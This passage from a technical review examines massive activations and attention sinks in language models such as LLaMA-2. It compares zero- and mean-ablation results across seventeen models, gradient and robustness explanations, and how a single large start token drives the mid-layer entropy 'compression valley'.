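$$C_{\mathrm{zero}}-C_{\mathrm{mean}}=\ell(0)-\ell(\mu).$$

The difference in performance between mean replacement and zeroing is the effect of removing the constant after the variation is gone. In both LLaMA-2 models, this difference accounts for nearly all of the performance loss from zeroing.

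Mean replacement removes little variation. The standard deviation of the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is 5.5% of its mean, so variation contributes 0.3% of the activation's mean square. In LLaMA2-13B, the mean is −1,277.5 and the standard deviation is 14.6, so variation contributes about 0.01%.

Even this small variation may largely cancel before it has any effect. The second-largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of −1,507.0 and a standard deviation of 83.0, also 5.5% of the mean. The matching percentages suggest that the two activations grow and shrink together from text to text, which would also fit the nearly constant direction that Wang and colleagues measured. RMSNorm would remove this shared change before the next block receives the state.

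Replacing massive activations with their means does no harm, which shows that the model makes almost no use of their variation around those means. Sun and colleagues needed the zeroing experiment to show that the constant values matter. But zeroing also puts the start token in an unfamiliar state, so the collapse may come partly from the effect of that state on later layers and partly from the loss of a value those layers use.

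Both edits are therefore awkward tests of an apparent boundary. Mean-ablation leaves the large value in place, so a similarity map of the edited model should still show a break at layer 2. Zero-ablation should remove a break that depended on the value, but it may damage the model so much that we can learn little about normal processing from its later layers.

### What the next block receives after zeroing

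A simplified start token shows how far zeroing four numbers can spread. Suppose it has 4,096 coordinates, with 2,500 at one of them, 1,500 at another and 0.2 at the other 4,094. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2500^2+1500^2+4094\times 0.2^2}{4096}}\approx 45.6 .$$

Without an edit, an ordinary coordinate therefore enters the next block at 0.0044. After zeroing, the root mean square is about 0.2 and the same coordinate enters at about 1, or about 228 times larger. The table leaves out the learned gains and adds two milder edits for comparison.

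| Edit | First large coordinate | Second large coordinate | Ordinary coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.9 | 32.9 | 0.0044 |
| halve both large values | 54.9 | 32.9 | 0.0088 |
| clamp both to 100 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 0.090 |
| zero both | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Halving the large values removes more than a thousand units from the stream but barely changes the next block's input. Clamping them to 100 removes over 90% of their size but still leaves two coordinates far above the rest. Zeroing them turns the token's hidden state by almost 90 degrees. In this example, the block depends on the state's direction and hardly on its length, so zeroing causes damage by changing the direction.

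The example covers only the next block. Halving or clamping might still cause problems in later layers, because it leaves a smaller vector in the stream. Those layers' updates are then larger relative to the vector and change its direction more easily.

In the unedited LLaMA2-7B, too, the two tokens with massive activations become nearly the same sparse vector after normalisation. In one of Sun and colleagues' test sentences, these tokens were the word "Who" and a newline, which are unrelated as text.

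The attention block multiplies the normalised vector by one matrix to get the token's key and by another to get its value vector, which other tokens receive if they attend to it. With two large coordinates $a$ and $b$, the key is approximately

$$k\approx 54.9\,g_a\,w_a+32.9\,g_b\,w_b,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the corresponding columns of the key matrix and $g_a$ and $g_b$ the gains. Nothing in this expression depends on the text. The value vector has the same form with other columns. After zeroing, both vectors come from the 4,094 ordinary coordinates instead, so they now depend on which word happens to come first.

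This can shift attention shares a great deal. Suppose a later token gives the start token a score of 1 and each of 100 other tokens a score of −5. Softmax assigns 80% of the attention to the start token and 20% to the others combined. If zeroing lowers the start token's score to −5, the others receive 99%, about five times as much as before, and pass on far more information than the later layers were trained to handle.

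The model also loses the nearly constant vector that the tokens with massive activations had added at every later position. Sun and colleagues compared this vector across several texts at layers 3, 15 and 30 of LLaMA2-7B and found that it hardly changed within each layer. They therefore describe massive activations as biases, like the constant $b$ in $Wx+b$.

An experimenter could test this explanation by zeroing the large values in the residual stream while giving every attention block the start token's original key and value vectors. If the model then worked normally, it would need the large values only to produce those vectors. If it still failed, the large values would have to affect it in some other way.

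### Seventeen models, from collapse to no effect

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, questioned whether results from two closely related models would generalize. They applied both edits to 17 models with massive activations, including LLaMA-2-7B; an eighteenth model, OLMo-2-7B, had none. They ran each model with a BOS token, which most deployed models use, and without one. The table gives the models' WikiText perplexities with the BOS token, sorted by the damage from zeroing.

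| Model | Unedited | Zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | over 10²³ times |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 5 million times |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 2,540 times |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 2,180 times |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 1,750 times |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 690 times |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 25 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 13 times |
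| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | +11% |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | +8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | +4% |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | +2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | +0.5% |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | +0.5% |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | none |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | −0.2% |

Mean replacement left all of these perplexities within about 0.02 of the original. The collapse under zeroing in LLaMA-2-7B is a solid result, but it is far from universal. (Owen and colleagues got a finite perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B where Sun and colleagues reported infinity, which was probably a numerical overflow.)

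The most extreme figures suggest that zeroing does more than withhold information. A model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 33,000 for Mistral-7B and 256,000 for Gemma-7B. Both models have far higher perplexity when their large values are set to zero, so they must be assigning very high probabilities to wrong tokens. Losing a useful constant would not necessarily cause this, but an unfamiliar internal state easily could.

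Owen and colleagues write that they have "yet to identify a clear indicator" of which models zeroing will harm. Zeroing had little effect on most of the models without gated feed-forward blocks (GPT-2, Phi-2, OPT and the two Falcons), but it did harm Falcon-7B, and it had little effect on several gated models. Model size doesn't predict the harm either. In the Gemma 3 family, zeroing barely affected the 1B and 12B models but multiplied the 4B model's perplexity by 25. Larger activations aren't necessarily more important. The massive activations in all three Gemma 3 models exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number that the common 16-bit format can hold, yet zeroing them barely affects the 12B model.

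The results show a weak pattern. Zeroing tends to cause severe damage when the large values rise quickly in the first layers, stay almost constant, and fall quickly at the end, as in LLaMA-2-7B. The damage is small in Falcon-2-11B, where the values rise in several steps across the intermediate layers. Gemma-7B is an exception, because zeroing is catastrophic even though its magnitudes spike at the last layer.

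The design of the edit may explain part of this pattern. Owen and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, zeroed the values once, where they first appeared. This removes them permanently in LLaMA-2-7B, where a single layer writes the values and the residual stream only carries them forward. In models where several layers add to the values, later layers could write them again. Phi-2 and OPT build up their massive activations gradually, and zeroing had practically no effect in either. Some of the models at the bottom of the table may therefore rely on large values that the edit did not permanently remove.

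Two results on GPT-2 give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Zeroing raised its perplexity by only 0.5%, but when Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from its hidden states, the loss rose by 0.80, which more than doubles perplexity. The edits are not equivalent, because Delisle and Tan changed every token along one direction, but both results could hold if GPT-2 rebuilds its large values after an early edit. Measuring the largest activation at every layer after the edit would show whether it does.

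If the large values do not return after removal, the models at the bottom of the table would be the best ones for testing an apparent boundary, because an experimenter could remove those values from the running model and repeat the readout without badly damaging its predictions.

### Removing the BOS token is a different edit

Zeroing the large values has a different effect from leaving out the BOS token that holds them. Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have no massive activations when the BOS token is missing. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the large values raised perplexity from 6.38 to 7.09, but leaving out the token raised it to 122.60. Most of the increase without the token must therefore come from something other than the missing large values. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing was more harmful, with a perplexity of 101.73 compared with 57.14 without the token.

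Mean replacement also did more harm in some of these runs. Without a BOS token, it raised the perplexity of Gemma-3-4B from 8.47 to 9.00 and Gemma-3-12B from 14.35 to 14.91. These two models have massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished" and "mass" as well as at the start of the text. Owen and colleagues used one mean for the start token and another for all later positions, so the second mean covers many words. A value that depends on the word has a larger $\delta_n$, and replacing the value with a pooled mean discards $\delta_n$. The 4% to 6% increase could mean that the models use some of this variation, but a mean that fits none of the words well could have the same effect.

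### When the two ablations agree

Zeroing and mean replacement should give similar results when the mean is close to zero. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, a study of grammar in seven language models. They looked for units (single coordinates of the hidden state at a particular layer) that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They tested mainly on BLiMP, which has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena.

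For each phenomenon, they used half the pairs to select the 1% of units with the strongest response. They zeroed these units and measured on the other half how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they zeroed an equal number of random units. To make sure they hadn't merely found outlier dimensions, they applied the same selection to grammatical sentences with arbitrary labels. Two halves of the data shared only about 1% of the selected units, whereas units that stood out because of the size of their activations would have appeared in both.

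Kryvosheieva and colleagues then repeated the test with mean-ablation and correlated the resulting accuracy drops with those from zeroing across the phenomena. The correlations ranged from 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but were 0.766 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.541 in GPT2-XL. They attribute the difference to the mean activations, which have magnitudes of about 0.00001 to 0.0001 in the five models with near-perfect agreement but are often well away from zero in GPT2-XL.

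This agreement is weaker evidence about individual units than it seems, because the replacement value was a single number, averaged over all units in all layers at the last token of each grammatical sentence. An average over so many positive and negative values can be close to zero even if particular units have large means. Both methods would then set a unit that is always 50 to zero or close to it, so their results would agree even if the model needs the 50. Detecting a constant like the one in LLaMA2-7B requires a separate mean for each coordinate, computed separately for the tokens where that coordinate is large.

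A badly chosen mean can also do harm. Mean-ablating random units lowered accuracy by 5.82%, over three times as much as zeroing them. The replacement value was practically zero in five of the seven models, so most of the extra damage presumably came from the other two, Gemma and GPT2-XL, where the shared mean may have been an unusual value for many of the ablated units.

### What the large values are for

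Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations provide the attention blocks with a constant. To support this, they trained a GPT-2 model with explicit attention biases, and it developed no massive activations. Work from 2026 proposes two other functions, one that operates during training and one that protects the model against small disturbances.

#### Scaling down gradients

In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) ask why a model would need extremely large activations if normalisation makes each block respond mainly to the direction of the hidden state. They look for the benefit in the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients, which indicate how each number in the network should change to reduce the loss.

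Attention passes information forward and gradients backward with the same weights. If $a_{ts}$ is the share of attention that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the output of the attention head for token $t$, then the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t .$$

A start token that receives 80% of the attention from each of 1,000 later tokens therefore also receives 80% of the gradient from each. Chen and colleagues measured gradients at the input to the attention block in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 positions.

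The gradient then has to travel back through RMSNorm, which shrinks it in proportion to the size of the hidden state:

$$\|\nabla_x\mathcal L\|\le\frac{\|\gamma\|_\infty}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\|g_y\| .$$

Here $g_y$ is the gradient arriving at the output of the normalisation, $\gamma$ is the vector of gains and $\|\gamma\|_\infty$ is its largest entry. In the simplified start token above, zeroing the two large values would raise this limit by a factor of 228 and enlarge the ordinary coordinates in the forward pass by the same factor. According to Chen and colleagues, massive activations grow during training because they limit the concentrated gradient. When they trained models with a modification that weakens this gradient, massive activations were much smaller but the attention sinks remained.

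None of this can directly explain why zeroing ruins LLaMA2-7B. Measuring perplexity requires no gradients, so the damage can't come from losing gradient attenuation. The account is about why the values arise, and a model could still come to depend on them later for another reason, for instance because its attention blocks learned to recognise the direction they produce. It might also never come to depend on them, which would fit the small effects in Gemma-3-12B and OPT-6.7B better than the idea that every model needs its massive activations as biases.

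Chen and colleagues also object that many edits to trained models change both the size and the direction of the hidden state. Zeroing is one such edit. Multiplying the start token's whole hidden state by 0.1 would change only its size, and RMSNorm would cancel that change before the next block. If the model still failed, the cause would have to be how later updates add to the smaller vector.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested the gradient formula by removing large coordinates one at a time from the start token or whichever token served as the sink. If the formula holds, the gradient multiplied by the root mean square should stay about the same whichever coordinate they remove. This product was 0.94 after they removed the largest coordinate and between 0.89 and 0.95 after they removed other large ones. The gradient therefore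 depends on the combined size of the token's coordinates, and the largest has no special role.

This result comes from a small model with 51 million parameters, where removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%. In LLaMA2-7B, two coordinates make up nearly all of the start token's size, and removing the larger would cut the root mean square roughly in half. McClendon and colleagues caution that their matched comparisons do not establish what happens in models where a few coordinates are far larger than the rest.

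They also found that the large values depend on training settings and chance. Weight decay is a standard technique that shrinks the weights during training. When they continued a run without it, the overall scale of the activations kept rising, whereas with it the scale fell. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds had no coordinate in common among their three largest. The forward pass therefore probably doesn't need an exact size or a particular coordinate, though a trained model may still depend on the direction it happened to learn.

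#### Keeping predictions stable

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that large values make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Their theory treats the network as a patchwork of regions. Inside a region the output is a linear function of the input (plus a constant), and at its edge some neuron switches on or off. For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the distance from a hidden state $x$ to this edge is

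$$\frac{|w^\top x+b|}{\|w\|}.$$

A very large coordinate in $x$ usually makes the numerator large, which moves the state away from the edge. A small disturbance is then less likely to push the state into another region.

They tested this by zeroing the largest activations in three small models and, as a control, zeroing the same number of random activations. Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same when an attacker makes small changes meant to alter them. Local complexity is the number of region edges that cut through a small neighbourhood of the input.

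| Model | Edit | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | none | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny (images) | largest 4 zeroed | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny (images) | random 4 zeroed | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT (Shakespeare) | none | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT (Shakespeare) | largest 4 zeroed | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT (Shakespeare) | random 4 zeroed | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
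| Pythia-160M | none | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| Pythia-160M | largest 6 zeroed | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| Pythia-160M | random 6 zeroed | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

The rise in local complexity supports the geometric part of the argument. The fall in consistency is harder to interpret because accuracy also fell, and any damage to a model may make it change its answers more easily. The random edits hardly affected accuracy, so they don't control for this. A better comparison would be an edit that lowers accuracy by the same amount but leaves the largest activations in place.

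Normalisation is another difficulty, and Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out both normalisation and attention. Without normalisation, a growing coordinate can keep pushing the state further from the edges. After RMSNorm, and before the gains are applied, the vector always has about the same length (64 for 4,096 coordinates), so once a few coordinates dominate, their further growth moves the state almost no further from the edges.

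Fahradyan and colleagues found the large values at every token in their GPT model and in the Pythia models, which makes them closer to outlier dimensions than to massive activations as Sun and colleagues define them. They argue that a language model needs these values at every token because it makes a prediction from each one. In LLaMA2-7B, the large values occur at only two tokens of a text, and in LLaMA2-13B at only one, so they can't directly keep the states of the other tokens away from region edges. Yet zeroing them ruins the predictions at those other tokens. Only attention carries information between tokens, so in these two models the damage must spread through attention, as Sun and colleagues' explanation requires.

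## The drop in entropy in the middle layers of Llama 3, Pythia and Qwen2

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model first mixes information between tokens, then compresses it, and finally refines its prediction. They place the boundaries between these stages where massive activations appear and fade. Much of their evidence is the compression valley, the fall and later recovery of entropy across the middle layers. They prove that a massive activation must lower the entropy, and they remove the valley by editing the model as it runs. This makes the cause of the valley unusually clear, but it is much less clear whether the valley reflects a stage of processing.

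### The three phases

In this account, roughly the first 20% of the layers, or only the first layer in some models, attend broadly and build up context. A massive activation then appears, usually at the start token. Until about 85% of the depth, many attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) give much of their attention to that token. This limits how much information the other tokens exchange, and entropy stays low. In the remaining layers, the tokens' norms become more alike, entropy recovers, and many heads focus on specific positions such as the previous token.

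Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked entropy, the norm of the start token and the sink rate across the layers of six models, including Pythia 410M, LLaMA3 8B and Qwen2 7B, on 7,500 maths problems. The sink rate is the share of heads in a layer that give the start token at least 30% of their attention on average. Where the norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, entropy fell and the sink rate rose. Changes in the norm from layer to layer had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later.

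The jump came at the same layer for every input to a given model (layer 5 in Pythia 410M). Code, prose and a second set of maths problems gave similar curves. During Pythia 410M's training, all three patterns appeared together around step 1,000 of 143,000.

The high correlation with entropy is less impressive than it looks, because the entropy is computed from data that includes the start token.

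### What matrix entropy measures

The measure comes from Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, who also described the compression valley. Take the hidden states of one text after one layer as a matrix $X$ with a row for each of its $T$ tokens. Its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r$ measure how much of the matrix lies along each of $r$ perpendicular directions, where $r$ is the rank of the matrix. Squaring them and dividing by their sum gives each direction's share, and the entropy of these shares is

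$$H(X)=-\sum_{j=1}^{r}p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

The entropy is $\log n$ when $n$ directions have equal shares and close to 0 when one direction has nearly all of the total. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and $e^{H}$ can be read as an effective number of directions.

Skean and colleagues define a family of such entropies and mostly use the version above. Another member is the logarithm of the effective dimension that Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen computed for protein models, except that matrix entropy doesn't subtract the average first, so a large constant vector counts in full.

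Skean and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has compressed much of the variation in its input into fewer dimensions. To test whether this matters in practice, they used each layer's hidden states as text embeddings on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer performed better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that middle layers keep useful information and discard noise.

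The drop in entropy in the middle layers was pronounced in models that predict the next token and milder in BERT, which fills in missing words. The middle layers of Mamba, which has no attention blocks, also changed markedly, so attention sinks can't be necessary for every change of this kind.

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses entropy to choose layers whose hidden states could help a small model draft text for a larger one. It treats differences in entropy as differences in how informative the layers are. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy was high after the first layer, dropped sharply, and then rose to a peak near layer 27. In Qwen3-4B, it also started high and fell, then peaked at layer 28. If the entropy calculation included the start token, much of this ranking may reflect how large that token's activations are compared with those of the other tokens.

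### Why one large token lowers the entropy

Let $x_0$ be the start token's hidden state and $x_1,\dots,x_{T-1}$ the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues define

$$M=\|x_0\|^2,\qquad R=\sum_{i\ge1}\|x_i\|^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac1R\sum_{i\ge1}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the start token. $M$ is the start token's squared size, $R$ is the total squared size of all the others, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the others line up with the start token. The theorem is

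$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R.$$

The proof uses the fact that the largest squared singular value is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all vectors $v$ of length 1, so any particular $v$ gives a lower bound. We take $v=x_0/\|x_0\|$, the direction of the start token. The start token's row then contributes $M$ to $\|Xv\|^2$, and every other row contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$, which adds up to $\alpha R$ over those rows.

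Dividing by the total, $M+R$, gives a lower bound on the share of the largest direction. With $c=M/R$,

$$p_1\ge p=\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

The entropy bound follows from asking how high the entropy could still be. For a given $p_1$, it is highest when the remaining $r-1$ directions divide the rest equally, so

$$H(X)\le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1).$$

We can replace $p_1$ with its lower bound $p$ as long as $p$ is at least $1/r$, which holds easily when the start token is massive. As $c$ grows, $p$ approaches 1 and the bound approaches 0. The same happens if all tokens align with the start token, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't expect this in practice.

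They compared the bound with measured values in Pythia 410M on 100 texts. The bound matched closely in layers 5 to 15, and it was almost as tight without $\alpha$. That simpler bound depends only on norms and the rank, so one can predict the entropy in these layers quite well without knowing the direction of any token's vector.

### A worked example

Suppose a text has 100 mutually perpendicular tokens. The start token has norm 100, and the other 99 have norm 1. Then $M=10{,}000$, $R=99$ and $\alpha=0$, so $p=10{,}000/10{,}099\approx0.990$. The bound limits the entropy to about 0.10 nats, or 1.1 effective directions, and the entropy equals this bound because the other tokens share the remainder equally. Without the start token, the entropy is $\log 99\approx4.60$ nats, or 99 effective directions, even though the other tokens haven't changed.

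| Norm of the start token | Its share of the total | Entropy with it | Entropy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 10 | 50.3% | 2.98 | 4.60 |
| 30 | 90.1% | 0.78 | 4.60 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.10 | 4.60 |

Whenever the start token is perpendicular to the rest, the entropy splits exactly into two parts. If $Y$ is the matrix of the other tokens,

$$H(X)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\,H(Y).$$

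When the start token has norm 100, the entropy of the other 99 tokens, $H(Y)$, contributes to $H(X)$ with a weight of about 1%. If those tokens collapsed from 99 directions to 10, which would be severe compression, $H(Y)$ would fall from 4.60 to 2.30 but $H(X)$ only from 0.10 to 0.08. The start token can therefore hide a real change in the other tokens, and it can also produce a drop in $H(X)$ when they have not changed.

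Entropy also depends on text length. With 999 ordinary tokens instead of 99, it would be 0.93 nats, because $R$ is ten times as large. The same dilution lowered the dominant component's share in longer texts for Pythia-160M.

RMSNorm rescales every token to about the same length before the model's blocks receive the matrix $X$. In the example, the entropy drops to 0.10 only in the residual stream. The rescaled matrix that the next block receives has 100 tokens of equal norm, so its entropy is $\log 100\approx4.61$ (before the learned gains).

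This makes it hard to accept the part of the three-phase account in which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that a few dominant directions in the middle layers preserve high-level context while the model discards redundancy. The direction that dominates the matrix is essentially that of the start token, and in LLaMA2-7B the direction of this vector barely changes from one text to another. If the first token is a BOS token, its hidden state in a next-token model can't depend on the text, because the token attends only to itself. Such a direction can't contain the context of a particular text. The other tokens may well hold compressed context, but the low entropy of the full matrix is not evidence that they do.

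### Removing the large token from the running model

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then tested the theorem's prediction with a forward edit. At the layer where massive activations arise, they left out what the feed-forward block adds to the start token:

$$x_0^{(\ell+1)}\leftarrow x_0^{(\ell)}+\mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x_0).$$

The attention block still updates the start token, and all other tokens go through both blocks at that layer as usual. Unlike in the zeroing experiments on LLaMA2-7B, the start token loses the feed-forward block's entire update, including its changes to ordinary coordinates.

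In LLaMA3 8B, editing the first layer was enough.

| Measurement | Normal model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the valley | 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Sink rate | 0.85 to 1.0 | 0 |
| Start token's norm against other tokens | about 100 times | within 2 times |

(A figure caption in the same paper puts the normal ratio at about 1,000.)

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the same entropy values both as normalised entropy and as bits. An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to 1.4 effective directions, so the edited model would still be almost completely compressed. If 0.5 is instead a fraction of the maximum, a text of 100 tokens would have about 10 effective directions. The second reading fits their conclusion much better, and it also fits the worked example, where 0.10 nats is 2% of the maximum for 100 tokens.

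Even on this reading, the edited model's entropy is only half the maximum, so its hidden states are still far from evenly spread. Some of this unevenness may come from the ordinary structure of language, since related words have related hidden states.

Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M build up their massive activations in more than one stage, so each needed edits at several layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues edited layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2 7B, and layers 0 and 5 to 7 in Pythia 410M. Editing any one stage reduced the compression only partly, and editing all of them eliminated it. An experimenter who edited just one of these layers and still saw entropy drop in the middle layers could wrongly conclude that massive activations were not responsible.

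They also tried a milder edit on Pythia 410M, clamping the values of the massive activation to a range from $-\gamma$ to $\gamma$ and varying $\gamma$. Lower norms go with weaker sinks, but the descriptions of the effect on compression conflict. Compression increases according to the figure caption, while according to the text entropy rises, which means less compression. The text is almost certainly right, because clamping lowers $M$ and so raises the limit on the entropy, and the other edits in the same model also raised entropy.

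The sinks responded less predictably than the entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suspect that this is due to how the sink score is calculated, which is plausible because a head counts only if it passes the 30% threshold. Normalisation may be another reason, because the attention block responds to a token's direction and, as the comparison of edits for LLaMA2-7B showed, clamping can remove most of the token's size before it changes that direction. Entropy depends on size, so it could recover well before the sinks weaken.

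### Where sinks and entropy come apart

In Pythia 410M, the full set of edits removed the compression but left the attention sinks in place. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues list this as an exception and suggest that sinks have different causes in different models. The exception is useful because the edit in LLaMA3 8B changed both the entropy and the attention pattern, so we can't tell from it which of the two matters for later processing. In the edited Pythia 410M, attention still concentrates on the start token but the entropy no longer falls. If lens and probe results for this model still changed with depth as they did before the edit, the drop in entropy would have little to do with those changes.

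Gemma 7B's entropy valley has a different cause. Its token norms start out very high, apparently because of the embeddings. The norms of the other tokens then shrink and recover in the late layers, while the start token's norm doesn't grow. This shrinking also raises the ratio $c=M/R$, so the theorem applies. But removing a feed-forward update from the start token wouldn't prevent this valley, because no such update causes it.

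OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS models still have attention sinks at the start token, along with massive activations, even though each attention head has a learned way to direct attention to no token, which might have made the sinks unnecessary. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the models still need a constant bias, which this option can't supply because it adds nothing to the output.

### The second border

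The first boundary of the compression phase is sharp because one or a few feed-forward blocks write the large values. The cause of the second boundary, at about 85% of the depth, is less clear.

Massive activations disappear later than that in several models, including LLaMA2-7B. In Llama 3 8B, the feed-forward block of the 32nd and last layer cancels them, according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Entropy starts to recover earlier because the norms of tokens other than the start token grow. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the average norm of these tokens begins to rise at around 40% to 60% of the depth, while the start token's norm levels off or declines. They note that models tend to make the norms similar by enlarging the smaller ones, without fully removing the large one.

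In the worked example, if the 99 ordinary tokens grew from norm 1 to norm 10 and the start token stayed at 100, the entropy would rise from 0.10 to 2.98, even though no token had changed direction and the massive activation was still there. So entropy could recover simply because blocks keep adding to the residual stream, which tends to increase the norms of ordinary tokens. The model wouldn't have to unpack compressed information.

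Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found separate evidence that attention changes with depth. They measured how widely tokens attend by averaging the entropy of each token's attention weights. This mixing score stayed above 0.7 in the early layers and fell to about 0.3 to 0.4 once massive activations appeared. Large values in the hidden state can't distort the score the way they distort matrix entropy, so its fall is better evidence of a real change at the first border than the valley in matrix entropy is.

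In the last layers, most models with rotary position encoding, a common method of representing word order, shifted to sharp attention on particular positions, while those without it returned to broader mixing.

Attention in the middle layers also varied with the text. Among 20,000 web texts, the prompts with the strongest and weakest sinks had nearly the same mixing in the early layers, but the strength of their sinks differed in the middle and late layers. The model's weights therefore seem to fix where the phase starts, while what the heads do within it depends partly on the input.

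### What the edits leave open

The theorem and the edits together strongly support the claim that massive activations cause the compression valley. The theorem shows that the entropy must fall when one token's activations are large enough, and the edits show that it stays high when they are kept from growing large. Both give much less support to the claim that models process text in three phases.

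Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report entropy, sink rates and norms for the edited models, but no loss, lens or probe results. LLaMA3 8B might still predict text well after the edit, which would mean that its next-token prediction does not depend on the low-entropy state. Or it might fail as badly as LLaMA2-7B did when Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations. Its prediction would then depend on something the edit removed, which might be the large value, the attention sinks, or the rest of the feed-forward update.

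The edits also don't show whether the ordinary tokens become compressed in the normal model. Removing the sinks changes the information that later tokens receive from the attention blocks, which changes their hidden states too. The entropy of 0.4 to 0.5 was measured on these altered states. A simple way to check the ordinary tokens would be to run the unedited model and leave the start token out of the matrix, but the paper's main text doesn't include this measurement.

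Delisle and Tan's results suggest that leaving out a single large token would remove most of the dip in entropy in Llama models with a BOS token, but perhaps not in Pythia, where several tokens can be large. A dip that remained after leaving out every large token would be evidence of compression in the states that hold the text.

### Lenses and probes across the valley

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied lenses and probes to the unedited models. These readouts can provide independent evidence for the phases, because a lens reads one token at a time and the start token's large activation isn't included when it reads another token.

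Measured with the logit lens, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from above 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. In several models it fell most sharply in the last phase. On multiple-choice questions, the larger models' accuracy stayed mostly flat until 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose steeply. The tuned lens gave about the same curves in the three models it was tested on, so the late rise probably isn't caused by the logit lens alone.

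This rise is the clearest change in the multiple-choice results, and it falls in the middle of the compression phase. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward blocks need several layers to process the compressed signal. They decline to treat the change as the start of another phase because it is "not cleanly demarcated by the emergence or dissipation of massive activations". This argument is somewhat circular, because if only massive activations can mark a border, every border will coincide with a change in them, whatever the lenses show. They also cite Csordás and colleagues in support of their last transition, which is at 85% of the network's depth, but the change in processing that Csordás and colleagues found is near the middle.

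Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained a probe on each layer for the same question sets and for judging whether a sentence is positive. They also repeated the 32 embedding tasks on larger models. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the model's depth, and on the embedding tasks it was 10% to 20% better there than in early or late layers. They conclude that compression helps such tasks by concentrating the relevant features in fewer dimensions.

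The match in depth is weak evidence for this. The compression phase covers 65% of the network, so a peak at a random depth would have about a two in three chance of falling inside it. If the border itself mattered, the probes should improve suddenly at the layer where the massive activation appears, and a peak somewhere in the middle half of the network doesn't show whether they do. A better test would be to train the same probes on the edited LLaMA3 8B, which lacks the valley. If they did as well there, low entropy would not be what makes middle layers good for embeddings.

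### A study that finds the middle layers weak

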